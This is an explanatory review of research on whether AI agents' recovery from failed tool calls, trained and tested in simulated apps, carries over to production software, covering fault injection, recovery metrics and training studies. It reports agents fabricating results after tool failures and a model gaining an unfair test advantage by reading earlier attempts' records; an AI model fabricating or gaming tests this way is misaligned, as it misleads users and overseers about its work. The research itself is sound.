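# Do recovery skills that AI agents learn in simulated apps carry over to production software?

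## What does it mean for a recovery skill to transfer?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Companies use agents inside business software to issue refunds, update customer records or close support tickets. This software sometimes fails, and an agent that cannot handle a failed call leaves work half done or does it twice. Developers therefore train and test agents to recover from such failures, increasingly in simulated apps, where failures do no harm. It is not yet known whether a recovery skill learned in a simulated app still works on live software. That question is easy to confuse with whether a good score in the simulated app predicts good results on live software.

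*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the simple loop behind OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, puts the user's request and a list of tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model produces either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model produces a message for the user.

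So the model learns of a failure only from the text the harness returns. *Advanced error handling*, from the payments company Stripe, explains that Stripe's code libraries can retry a failed request automatically, so a harness that uses them will fix some problems before the model sees them. A recovery score therefore measures the model and the harness together. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from the AI company Anthropic, defines agent evaluation the same way.

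### Simulated apps, developer copies and production systems

A simulated app is an imitation of a software service, with its own data and tools, that developers build for training or testing and can reset at will. A simulated payments app might be just a small database of orders and a few functions that read and change it. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, give the usual reasons for building one: practice on real systems is expensive, risks harm, exposes private data, and can't be repeated under the same conditions. In a simulated app, a developer can make the refund function fail on purpose, a technique called fault injection, without any customer losing money.

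Resets matter because leftovers from earlier attempts distort the results, so Anthropic advises starting every attempt from a clean environment. In some of the company's internal tests, its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes from previous attempts. Scoring is also easier in a simulated app. If an agent says it has booked a flight, a script can check whether the reservation exists in the database. Anthropic's sample refund test likewise checks that the ticket has the status "resolved" and the refund the status "processed". But there is a risk of false confidence when the tests do not match real use. Li and colleagues found that researchers have established ways to check whether a simulated environment is correct, but have done much less work on how to check its fidelity.

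In a developer copy, the vendor's own service answers the calls, but without real consequences. In Stripe's test environment, according to Stripe's *Testing use cases*, a call returns a simulated refund object, card networks process nothing, no money moves, and customers get no email by default. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, offers a Partial Copy with all of a company's configuration and a sample of its data, and a Full Copy that replicates the whole live installation. These copies are closer to production software than an imitation is, but a customer can refresh a Partial Copy only every five days, which is too infrequent for training that needs a fresh start at each attempt.

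In production software, an agent's actions affect real users, money or records. For example, a refund goes through a card network to a person.

### The parts of a recovery

Recovery means noticing that something went wrong, working out what, choosing a response and checking that it worked. Suppose a customer has returned a $40 kettle. The agent calls the refund tool, the harness sends the request to the payments service, and thirty seconds later the harness reports that the call timed out.

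The agent needs no skill to detect the failure here because the harness returns an error. If the service had instead returned a normal-looking reply with the wrong amount, the agent would have had to notice the mismatch itself.

Diagnosis is harder because the request may never have arrived, or the service may have paid the refund but the confirmation was lost on the way back (a lost acknowledgement). Stripe warns developers that after a failed connection they may not know whether the service received or executed the request, and that reconnecting does not resolve the uncertainty.

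The response should work in both cases. Stripe advises repeating the request with the same parameters and the same idempotency key, an identifier that lets the server recognise a repeat and perform the operation only once. This is safe for 24 hours. After that, Stripe may have discarded the key, so a repeat could run as a new request. The agent should then look up the refund to find out what happened, or ask Stripe's support staff.

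Search is an unreliable way to verify a recent refund. Stripe cautions that a new object may not appear in search results immediately, and that repeating a request because its object seems to be missing can create a duplicate. The agent should fetch the refund by its identifier or, if the request timed out before returning one, look for it with the service's list function, which is up to date.

Another agent might skip the diagnosis and send a new refund request after every timeout. In a simulated app where an injected timeout always means that nothing happened, the database will show one refund and the test will pass. On the live service, the same habit will sometimes refund the customer twice, for a total of $80. A pass-or-fail check in that simulated app would pass both this agent and the careful one, so training against it would reward them equally.

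### Skill transfer and score prediction

Skill transfer is about whether training in the simulated app makes an agent better at recovering in production. Score prediction is about whether agents that score well when tested in the simulated app also recover well in production. Either can occur without the other, as the invented figures below illustrate for two simulated apps, with three agents that practised in each. Each percentage is the share of failures from which the agent recovers.

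| Simulated app | Agent | Simulated score after training | Live recovery before training | Live recovery after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| First | B | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| First | C | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Second | D | 90% | 40% | 75% |
| Second | E | 85% | 40% | 80% |
| Second | F | 80% | 40% | 85% |

Training in the first app did not improve recovery in production, but the app's scores still rank agents A, B and C correctly, so a company choosing among them would pick the best one. The second app roughly doubled recovery in production for all three agents trained in it, but its scores would lead a company to pick D, the weakest of the three.

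Robotics researchers have already had to separate these questions. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, ran nine navigation models on a real robot in a laboratory and in a scanned replica of the same room. They said that their question was about testing and required no view on whether to train in simulation. They measured the correlation between simulated and real performance, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation. For success rates, the correlation was 0.18 with the simulator's standard settings and 0.844 after they adjusted those settings, so developers can improve how well a simulator predicts real performance.

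The first pattern in the table has a close real counterpart in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations* (Silwal, Yadav and colleagues, 2023), which compared several pre-trained networks that turn camera images into input for a robot's controller. Scores in simulation correlated at 0.929 with scores on real robots when the real robots' controllers had learned from real demonstrations. When the controllers had learned in simulation, success on real robots fell to near zero on most tasks. With one of the networks, a robot arm picked up a bottle in 87% of simulated attempts, in 87% of real attempts after real demonstrations, and in none after simulated ones. Navigation towards a photographed goal was the exception, with up to 90% success on the real robot after training purely in simulation. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing a network but,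 for most tasks, not for learning the skill. The study did not involve software or recovery from failures, but it shows that the distinction matters in practice.

### The sim-to-real gap and where it comes from

Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, defined the gap between simulation and reality for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, carried the definition over to agents that run on language models:

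G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

π is the policy, the rule that chooses the agent's next action from everything it has seen so far. For a software agent, the policy is in effect the model in its harness, and it has to be the same in both settings. ψ is a measure of performance, with ψₛ its value in the simulation and ψᵣ its value in the real setting. G is the gap between them, ψₛ − ψᵣ. Agent A in the table has a gap of 90 − 30 = 60 percentage points. Agent F has a gap of −5 points because it does slightly better in the live app than in the simulated one.

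Da and colleagues write that any measure can be used, provided that it is calibrated and applied identically in simulation and production. A sensible choice for recovery is the conditional recovery rate, which is the share of runs that succeed despite a fault, counting only tasks where the agent succeeds without the fault. Plain task success would mix poor recovery with every other reason an agent might do worse in production. Applying the measure identically is the hard part. If a script counts refunds in the simulated database while the live team counts tickets that no customer reopened, subtracting one result from the other compares two different things.

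A small G doesn't mean that an agent recovers well, because an agent that never recovers in simulation or production has a gap of zero. G also doesn't show whether training helped, which requires comparing live performance before and after training. How well simulated scores predict live ones depends on how much G varies between agents. If every agent scored exactly 40 points lower in production, simulated scores would predict live scores perfectly, even if the live scores were low.

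Liu and colleagues use the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of step-by-step decisions, to find the sources of the gap between simulation and reality. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action a. The environment then moves from state s to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and a reward scores the result. A simulation can differ from reality in its observations, actions, transitions or reward.

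Observations differ when live text is messier or more varied than the text used in testing. Liu and colleagues use language as their example, citing an earlier study in which GPT-5's error rate on tool calls rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when the instructions were in Chinese instead of English. Models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in its parameters in the user's language where the software expected English.

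The available actions differ when a live system offers more tools than the simulated app, or more confusing ones. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four headings and ties its test cases to documented failures. In one, taken from a bug report, OpenAI's kit for building agents froze when two servers registered tools under the same name.

Liu and colleagues classify timeouts and partial failures under transitions, so the kettle refund belongs there in their scheme. In AgentRobustBench, the harness intercepts the agent's first call and returns an error in place of the result, and a retry with the correct tool earns full credit. A live payments service may already have sent the money when the agent sees an error, so a retry could send a second refund.

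Rewards differ when the simulated score omits something the business cares about, such as the delay and expense that Liu and colleagues point to. If training rewards only a processed refund, nothing teaches the agent to avoid a slow tool or one with a hidden usage fee. The formula can still be used if ψ is the same measure in simulation and production, even if it is stricter than the training reward.

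The boundaries between the four headings are not always clear. If a refund goes through but its confirmation is lost, the transition was normal and the fault was in the observation. Liu and colleagues also put delays in a service's response under actions, but put timeouts, which are overlong delays, under transitions. The headings work well as a checklist for building a simulated app, but less well for identifying what caused a 30-point drop.

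Liu and colleagues present their framework as a research agenda, a "Blue Sky" proposal, and do not measure whether recovery transfers to production. Tests that share its outlook do not yet measure this either. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) disturbs phone apps on an emulator with pop-ups, delays and dropped taps, then subtracts the success rate under disturbance from the rate without it. Zhou and colleagues do the corresponding subtraction for tool calls and call the result a sim-to-real gap. Both numbers in each subtraction come from benchmark runs, so neither study gives a value for ψᵣ.

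## How well do agents recover from failures injected in benchmarks?

To make tool calls fail on purpose, developers usually put a small program called a fault injector between the agent and its tools. In the kettle example, the refund request reaches the injector before it reaches the simulated payments app. The injector compares the request with a rule, such as "fail the first refund call". If the rule doesn't apply, the injector forwards the request and passes back the app's answer. If it does apply, the agent receives something else:

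- a timeout
- a rate-limit error, meaning that the caller has sent too many requests and should wait
- a schema error, as if the vendor had renamed the "amount" parameter overnight
- corrupted data, such as a refund of $28 when the app recorded $40, or only half of the customer's orders

The first three are loud failures because they return an error. Corrupted data is a silent failure because the response looks normal but its content is wrong. The rule also sets how long the fault lasts. A transient fault clears after a call or two, so a retry works. A permanent fault never clears, so the agent has to find another way to finish the task or tell the user that it can't.

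Some benchmarks inject faults at random. *ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2025) draws a random number at each tool call to decide whether to inject a fault and which one. At the medium setting, 17.5% of calls fail, so a task that needs two calls has no faults about two times in three (0.825² ≈ 0.68). Other benchmarks fix the faults in advance. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) includes the fault in each task's description, so a rerun reproduces it exactly. An agent may still not encounter a fixed fault. When Kraishan (2026) removed one tool or renamed one of its parameters in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents called the affected tool in only 71% and 74% of trials, respectively.

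Injected errors are often simpler than real ones. When ReliabilityBench injects a fault that a retry can fix, it returns an error message without running the tool, so retrying can't issue the same refund twice.

### The conditional recovery rate

To keep skill at recovery apart from skill at the task, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, defined the conditional recovery rate as a probability:

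P(success | fault, success without the fault)

They estimated it by running each task twice with the same random seed, once without the fault and once with it. Let Cᵢ be 1 if the agent completes task i without the fault and 0 otherwise, and let Fᵢ be the same for the run with the fault. Over N tasks:

plain success under faults = ΣFᵢ / N

conditional recovery rate = ΣCᵢFᵢ / ΣCᵢ

Here are two invented agents, each with 100 tasks. Neither completes any task with the fault that it fails without it.

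| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without the fault | 90 | 50 |
| Of these, also completed with the fault | 45 | 40 |
| Plain success under faults | 45% | 40% |
| Conditional recovery rate | 50% | 80% |

Agent A completes more tasks under faults because it is better at the tasks themselves, but Agent B is much better at recovering. A company choosing an agent to deploy might still prefer A, but a developer checking whether recovery training worked needs the last row. In UndoBench, two small Llama models completed 84% of tasks when no fault was injected, but their conditional recovery rate was 47% when a confirmation was lost.

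The conditional rate has its own weakness because agents can behave differently from run to run. If a fault is harmless and an agent completes any task with probability p, independently on each run, its conditional recovery rate is p. An agent with p = 0.8 would seem not to recover from one harmless fault in five. Using the same random seed for both runs should reduce this problem, but many commercial models don't let users set the seed. Kraishan measured this variation by running the same model on the same task twice without any fault. The two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so Kraishan used 63.3% instead of 100% as the baseline for recovery under faults.

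Other benchmarks count recoveries differently again, so percentages from different benchmarks are not comparable. ReliabilityBench mainly reports task success. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, whose recovery rate covers every run in which the agent met the fault and counts giving up as a recovery if the task has become impossible.

### Loud failures

Aayush Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old models, on 20 simulated tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta injected one type of fault at a time to find out which did the most damage. Agents completed 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with partial responses, 96.25% with a mixture of faults and 93.75% with rate limits. Gupta concluded that rate limits do the most damage, and noted that agents tended to abandon a rate-limited task when they should have retried.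 But each percentage comes from 80 runs, so agents failed only two more runs with rate limits than with the mixture. They may also have encountered no fault in many of the 80 runs.

Gupta's count of individual faults comes closer to measuring recovery. An agent that alternated between reasoning and tool calls recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%). An agent that also wrote reflections on its failures recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). Gupta advises developers to expect an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark to score 70% to 80% in production. That range is a guess, since the study included no production system.

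Rate limits were also hard to recover from in ToolMisuseBench, which has 6,800 simulated tasks with strict limits on steps, calls and retries. Success was zero on tasks with rate limits or authorization failures, and about 50% on tasks with timeouts or changed schemas. However, Sigdel and Baral tested three scripted programs and no language model, so these figures only show how hard the benchmark is for simple rules. Their results still show that a recovery score can rise sharply while the completion rate barely changes. Adding a repair rule to a script raised its recovery score on timeouts from 0% to 50%, but the share of those tasks it completed rose only from 49.9% to 50.2%.

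Some of the trouble with rate limits comes from the harness. In *AgentFaultBench*, Sachin Gupta (2026) gave agents access to an isolated installation of GitLab, real software for storing code and tracking issues, and injected errors between GitLab and the agent. With a basic harness, GPT-4o mini fully completed 21 of 48 runs with rate limits. When the harness also retried once automatically, the same model fully completed 46 of 48.

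ToolMaze gives the broadest comparison of loud failures with silent ones. Zhu and colleagues built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools and ran each task without a fault and with four kinds of fault. They tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six models with downloadable weights: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1, MiniMax M2.7 and three versions of Qwen. The table shows the average recovery rate across the nine models when the prompt warned them that tools might fail.

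| | Loud failure | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | 81.4% | 27.7% |
| Permanent | 38.1% | 17.6% |

With the warning, a loud transient failure lowered the best models' completion rates very little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 75.5% of tasks with such a failure and about 77% without one. Permanent failures are harder because retrying doesn't help, and the agent must find a substitute tool or recognise that none exists. Models did best when a single step had an equivalent substitute, and worse as the number of possible routes grew.

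Kraishan found the same divide in a different benchmark, with six models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3. Agents reached the same state as a fault-free run in 59.6% of trials after a timeout and 59.2% after a parameter was renamed. Neither figure is clearly different from the 63.3% agreement between two fault-free runs. When a tool disappeared permanently, the figure fell to 39.9%.

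### Silent failures

*When Tools Fail* says in its abstract that silent failures reduce recovery by "around 37%". This figure is the average difference between the two columns of the table, so it means 37 percentage points. The average recovery rate falls from about 60% to about 23%, a relative drop of more than half. The gap is smaller for permanent faults only because agents already recovered poorly from the loud ones.

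Those rates come from models that had been warned. The warning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate on tasks with a silent transient fault from 5.75% to 27.75%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 6.75% to 43.25%. Zhu and colleagues call the problem over-trust in tool outputs. The size of the improvement suggests that models can catch many corrupted values when they look for them, but usually don't look. A flaw in ToolMaze's harness may also have affected some scores. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that when a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the harness ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the history. The model then continued as if every call had run.

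Prompts meant to help agents recover do not always work. Kraishan added a line asking two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected, and detection of silent failures went from 60.6% to 59.6%. ToolMaze's prompt was more specific, describing possible failures and outlining ways to recover. But specific advice can also lower success rates. In AgentFaultBench, GPT-4o mini's success rate was 65.7% with a neutral message and 57.4% with one that listed unfinished steps and told the agent to report any that remained blocked. In all 20 cases where the agent succeeded only with the neutral message, it had met a temporary rate limit, and with the more specific message it gave up without calling another tool.

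To separate noticing a failure from recovering from it, Kraishan had a language model read what each agent wrote after the affected call and judge whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with loud failures, 58.8% of trials with silent ones, and 26.8% of trials where the call had worked properly. Compared with working calls, silent failures raised the rate by 32 points and loud ones by about 65. The rates for the three kinds of loud failure were within a point of each other, although these failures require quite different responses, so agents seem to react to the error message itself.

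In Kraishan's study, reasoning models recovered from failures about as often as their non-reasoning counterparts. They noticed failures 9.3 points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often.

Silent corruption hardly lowered recovery in this study. Agents reached the expected final state in 60.4% of trials with corrupted data, close to the 63.3% baseline, even though they missed the corruption in 41% of those trials. This result seems to contradict ToolMaze's because the two benchmarks measure different things. Kraishan's injector changed only the value that the agent saw, and the score depended only on the final state of the simulated app. An agent that refunds the correct $40 but tells the customer to expect $28 therefore still reaches the correct final state. ToolMaze counts a recovery only when the agent responds to the fault, by retrying or taking another route.

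### Made-up answers

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) studied what agents tell users after a failure. They gave agents 30 tasks with known answers in a sandbox containing real files, small databases and a local web server. They sorted the final answers from 2,100 runs with faults into three groups. A correct answer was right, whatever route the agent took. In an honest failure, the agent either gave no result or reported that the data was unavailable. In a fabrication, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact.

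| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, a file read returned only half of the rows in a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. "Fabrication" is a strong word for this, since the agent invented nothing and its arithmetic was correct, but whoever receives the report still gets a false total. The 38.3% figure probably understates the problem, because in 84 of the 307 runs where the partial-data fault fired, it left the response unchanged.

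Agents seem to make up answers more often after few retries than after many. Where a permanent fault returned a visible error, agents that retried the same call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for those that retried three or more times. With partial or malformed data, agents repeated the affected call at most once in 91% of runs, and they mostly took the data as valid when it first arrived.

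Kaynar and colleagues then tested whether the content of the tool's response caused the fabrication. They varied only that content, keeping the tool, the moment of the fault and its duration the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when the tool refused access. This is good evidence that plausible but misleading data causes more fabrication than a refusal, at least for the four models in the study.

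Those models were Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), DeepSeek V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. DeepSeek V4 fabricated least, in 5.5% of all runs with faults, but it still fabricated in 27.2% of runs with partial data. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the correct answer nearly as often as DeepSeek V4 (62.9% against 67.6%) but fabricated more than three times as often (19.0%). The two models would therefore score close together on a benchmark that counted only correct answers.

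### Recovery from agents' own errors

Agents appear to recover better from their own errors than from injected ones. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected records of agents using desktop applications and websites, without injecting any failures. They marked each point where the agent went wrong, for instance by typing an airport code into the address bar. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one.

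On desktop tasks, agents corrected 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) without help. On web tasks, they corrected 66 of 201 (32.8%). Half of the corrections took no more than two steps on the desktop and three on the web, although the slowest took 78. These step counts exclude errors that agents never corrected. The gap between desktop and web is hard to interpret because the models differed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 did the desktop tasks, and GPT-5 did the web tasks. The desktop models can be compared more fairly on tasks where all three made errors. On those tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 43.8% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 64.4%.

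Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they corrected every error, but just 18.0% when they corrected only some and 20.6% when they corrected none.

Duan and colleagues also measured how often agents that had corrected one error then corrected a second. Agents corrected the second error 76.0% of the time when it was the same type as the first, and 47.5% of the time when it was a different type. This is weak evidence that experience with one type of error may not help much with another, even within a single task. But the gap could also arise because some types of error are easier to correct than others, which the study did not rule out.

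Recovering from injected faults takes partly different skills from correcting one's own mistakes. An agent that types into the wrong field can see the text there and move it. If a service is down or returns stale data, the agent may have nothing to correct and no sign that anything is wrong. A high rate of self-correction is encouraging, but agents still need to be tested with faults in their tools.

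Whether a response works also depends on the error. Retrying is a good response to a temporary timeout but useless if the request itself is wrong. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) injected faults into tools and found that agents retried the same tool after their first failed call in 44% to 76% of runs, depending on the model, and stopped immediately in fewer than 12%.

The second case is common in *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), which tested agents on replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, again with no injected faults. A language model labeled the errors and recovery strategies in 4,032 runs by nine models, most of them small or inexpensive: DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral, Qwen3-VL, Kimi K2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash, gpt-oss-120b, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Scout. Looking up the correct value, such as a channel's identifier, was associated with higher scores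 for eight of the nine models, and repeating the same call was associated with failure, also for eight. These are only correlations, and hard tasks may cause both repeated calls and low scores.

Recovery from wrong parameters rose by 21 points when the prompt included the service's documentation. Agents waited and then retried in only 0.3% of runs, so Agent-Diff provides almost no evidence of how they handle a temporarily unavailable service.

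### Larger and newer models

Zhu and colleagues found that, among the six models with downloadable weights, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of 17.85 points in task completion without faults, but only 4.88 points in recovery rate. They say, based on the ratio of these gains, that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly than basic execution. The ratio comes from straight lines fitted to just six models, which also differ in more than size because they come from four developers with different training methods.

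*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing two sizes of one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. The faults, which were mostly permanent, cut the average score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The 120-billion-parameter version kept no larger a share of its fault-free score than the 20-billion-parameter version. The comparison covers only two sizes, but it agrees with ToolMaze's finding that size alone does little to improve recovery.

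Newer models did better in a later AgentFaultBench experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the correct final state in 84 of 96 runs, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83, with one outcome unknown. The fault made the other 12 runs impossible to complete, so both models succeeded in every recoverable run with a known outcome. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 67 runs under the same recovery rules.

This benchmark is too easy to show where current models fail to recover. Its tasks are short, and the prompt gives the agent the exact text to write. The harness also handled part of the recovery automatically, and Gupta did not repeat the experiment with that feature off, so it is unclear how much of the perfect score is due to the models.

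## Can recovery be trained in a simulator, and does it carry over to other simulators?

Training on injected faults makes agents recover better in the simulator where they trained. The improvement carries over to other simulators, but it is usually smaller there. Few studies measure recovery separately from overall task success. The most detailed evidence comes from *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Amazon researchers for training and testing agents.

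### How Bench2Robust trains recovery

Random faults make it hard to tell a good response from a lucky one. If a failed refund call happens to work the second time, an agent that retries everything looks skilful. If the call keeps failing, an agent that sensibly retried it gets no credit. Bench2Robust therefore fixes in advance which response can succeed in each run:

- **Retry:** the original tool stays available, so trying again works.
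- **Switch:** the injector blocks one tool for the whole run, and the agent has to find another route, such as looking up the order through the customer's account.
- **Stop:** the injector blocks every route, so the agent should hand the task to a person.

Calls to unblocked tools can also fail at random. Each call has a 60% chance of having no fault, a 26% chance of a loud fault and a 14% chance of a silent one. The loud faults are timeouts (6%), rate limits and server errors (5% each), malformed responses (4%), and login errors and changed schemas (3% each). The silent faults are missing data and wrong values (5% each) and stale data (4%). At these rates, fewer than one in twenty runs of six calls would have no fault. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues call this a severe stress test and say that it does not estimate how often real services fail.

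The injector also limits its random faults to five per run and two in a row from the same tool. A call that hits a loud fault never executes, so a retry can't issue a second refund. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves out requests that take partial effect before failing.

The reward for each run depends on whether the agent completed the task:

completed: efficiency × repetition

not completed: 0.3 × (required actions done / required actions) × repetition

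Efficiency is 1 for runs of up to 12 turns and falls by 0.02 for each further turn, to a minimum of 0.3. Repetition is normally 1, but drops to 0.5 if the agent makes the same call three times and to 0 if it makes it four times. An agent that completes a refund in 20 turns earns 0.84, or 0.42 if it made the same call three times. An agent that does two of three required actions and then stops earns 0.2. Without this partial credit, 38% of the training tasks would have given the model nothing to learn from, because every attempt at a given task would have earned the same reward.

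The reward has no bonus for stopping when a task is impossible, because the researchers worried that one would teach agents to give up too early. They therefore do not claim that training taught the agent when to stop, and they tested it only on tasks it could complete.

Training had five stages. The first used only retry runs, with at most two random faults each. The second added runs with a blocked tool, and the third raised the limit to five faults. Impossible runs made up 10% of the fourth stage and 25% of the fifth. The model attempted each task 16 times, eight with faults and eight without, and learned from the differences in reward. The researchers also penalised it for drifting too far from its original behaviour, because without the penalty it began to repeat itself and training collapsed within 30 iterations.

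### Bayesian Tool Memory

An untrained model rarely recovers by chance, so at first there is little success to reward. To help it along, the researchers added recovery advice to the prompt, which they call Bayesian Tool Memory. It has three parts:

- an estimate, for each tool and type of error, of how often a run still succeeds after that error
- a list of which tools can replace which
- rules, such as retrying at least once, checking the data after switching tools, and handing over to a person only after trying the alternatives

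The estimates come from the untrained model's runs on the training tasks. For each tool and error, the memory keeps two counts, α for runs that succeeded after the error and β for runs that did not, and gives the model α / (α + β). If both counts start at 1 and 12 of 20 runs succeed after a timeout, the estimate is 13/22, or 59%. This estimates how often runs succeed after the error, not how often a retry works, because a run may have succeeded for another reason.

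Developers can also give the memory to a model at run time, whether or not they have trained the model. In the main tests, the memory updated its counts after every task, using the benchmark's check of whether the agent had succeeded. A company using the memory on live software would need another way to check for success.

### Results on retail, airline and telecom tasks

Before training anything, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues tested seven models on ten sets of simulated tasks. Faults lowered the success rate in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points. The one exception was Qwen3-8B on a set of 50 airline tasks, where the difference was within the noise. Success rates also fell for larger models, with Qwen3-235B dropping from 57.9% to 42.1% on one retail set.

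The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on 937 retail tasks. They tested it on 402 other retail tasks and on three kinds of task it had not trained on. The table shows the share of tasks completed under faults with each benchmark's original tools. The function-calling tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a general test of tool use. In each row, the memory contains advice for that row's tools.

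| Tasks | Untrained | Training only | Memory only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail (402) | 20.1% | 26.4% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| Airline (584) | 30.7% | 33.4% | 36.6% | 39.7% |
| Function calling (200) | 13.5% | 15.0% | 16.5% | 18.5% |
| Telecom (114) | 19.3% | 20.2% | 21.1% | 21.9% |

On retail tasks, training raised success under faults by 6.3 points but left success without faults almost unchanged (64.3% before, 64.5% after). This suggests that the agent became better at recovering rather than at retail tasks in general. Memory alone raised success under faults by 16.8 points but increased token use by more than half. With both training and memory, the agent still completed far fewer tasks under faults than without them.

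Memory and training helped with different faults. Memory raised success by 18 to 25 points on timeouts, rate limits, server errors and malformed responses, but lowered it by 4.6 points when a tool returned wrong values. Training the model as well added 10 to 13 points on login errors, changed schemas and wrong values.

The gains from training were smaller on the new tasks: 2.7 points on airline tasks (about sixteen additional tasks), 1.5 on function calling (about three) and 0.9 on telecom (about one). The researchers ran each test once. If we treat the trained and untrained results as independent samples, the standard error is about 2.7 points for the airline difference and about 3.5 for the function-calling difference, so neither is clearly above zero.

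Training had less room to help on some tasks than on others. On telecom, the untrained model completed only 21.1% of tasks even without faults, and perfect recovery would have added less than two points. The telecom result is therefore almost no evidence about transfer. Comparing each gain with the success lost to faults is somewhat more informative. Training recovered about 14% of the loss on retail tasks, 9% on airline tasks and 8% on function calling. If these estimates are right, more than half of an already modest benefit carried over.

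The study has only one training run per model, so another run might have transferred better or worse. A second model, Qwen3-8B, gained 4.1 points on retail tasks from training, but the study does not report its results on other tasks. The same injector produced the faults in all four rows of the table, so the airline test shows whether recovery carries over to new tasks and tools, but not to failures that behave differently.

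### PALADIN's tests on unseen tools

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) report much larger gains from training an agent by imitation instead of trial and reward. They started with tasks from ToolBench, an existing tool-use benchmark, cut each record off at the first failure, and had GPT-5 write a recovery. This produced more than 50,000 examples, about 80% of them with failures. They gave extra weight to the text of the recovery steps during training.

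At run time, PALADIN matches each error to the closest of more than 55 stored example failures and follows the recovery recorded with it. This resembles Bench2Robust's combination of training and memory. The table shows the share of failures from which agents recovered.

| Model | Untrained | Trained | Trained, with example bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
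| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |

Training contributed more than the run-time help for three of the four models, unlike in Bench2Robust. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which gained 26.8 points from training and 31.2 from the example bank. But the tests may have favoured the trained agents. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries used in training, simulated the tools during the tests, and graded the results against a list of expected strategies, so an agent could score well partly because it had learned to imitate GPT-5's recoveries.

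The evidence for transfer has the same problem. Vuddanti and colleagues say that PALADIN keeps 95.2% of its recovery performance on unseen tools. Its recovery rates were also only 2 to 6 points lower on tasks from another benchmark, ToolReflectEval, but they reran those tasks in their own simulator with the same grader. The recovery rates they report for errors missing from the example bank match the main results to the decimal place for all four models, so it is unclear whether those rates come from a separate test.

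### Training and testing in different simulators

A stronger test would change the source of the faults as well as the tasks. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *Learning to Act under Noise*. They trained two Qwen3 models in automatically generated apps, while another language model made tool calls fail or return truncated, misleading or redundant results, and made the simulated users vague or inconsistent. They then tested the agents on AgentNoiseBench, which adds its own disturbances to retail, airline, telecom, delivery and other tasks.

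Training with noise raised average success across the six noisy task sets by 3.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 4.7 points for the 32-billion-parameter one, compared with the same training without noise. On the same kinds of task without noise, it raised success by only 1.3 and 1.8 points, so most of the improvement seems to be in coping with disturbances. But the noisy tests mix difficult users with faulty tools, so they don't show how much tool recovery improved. Several of the same researchers also built AgentNoiseBench, whose disturbances resemble those used in training.

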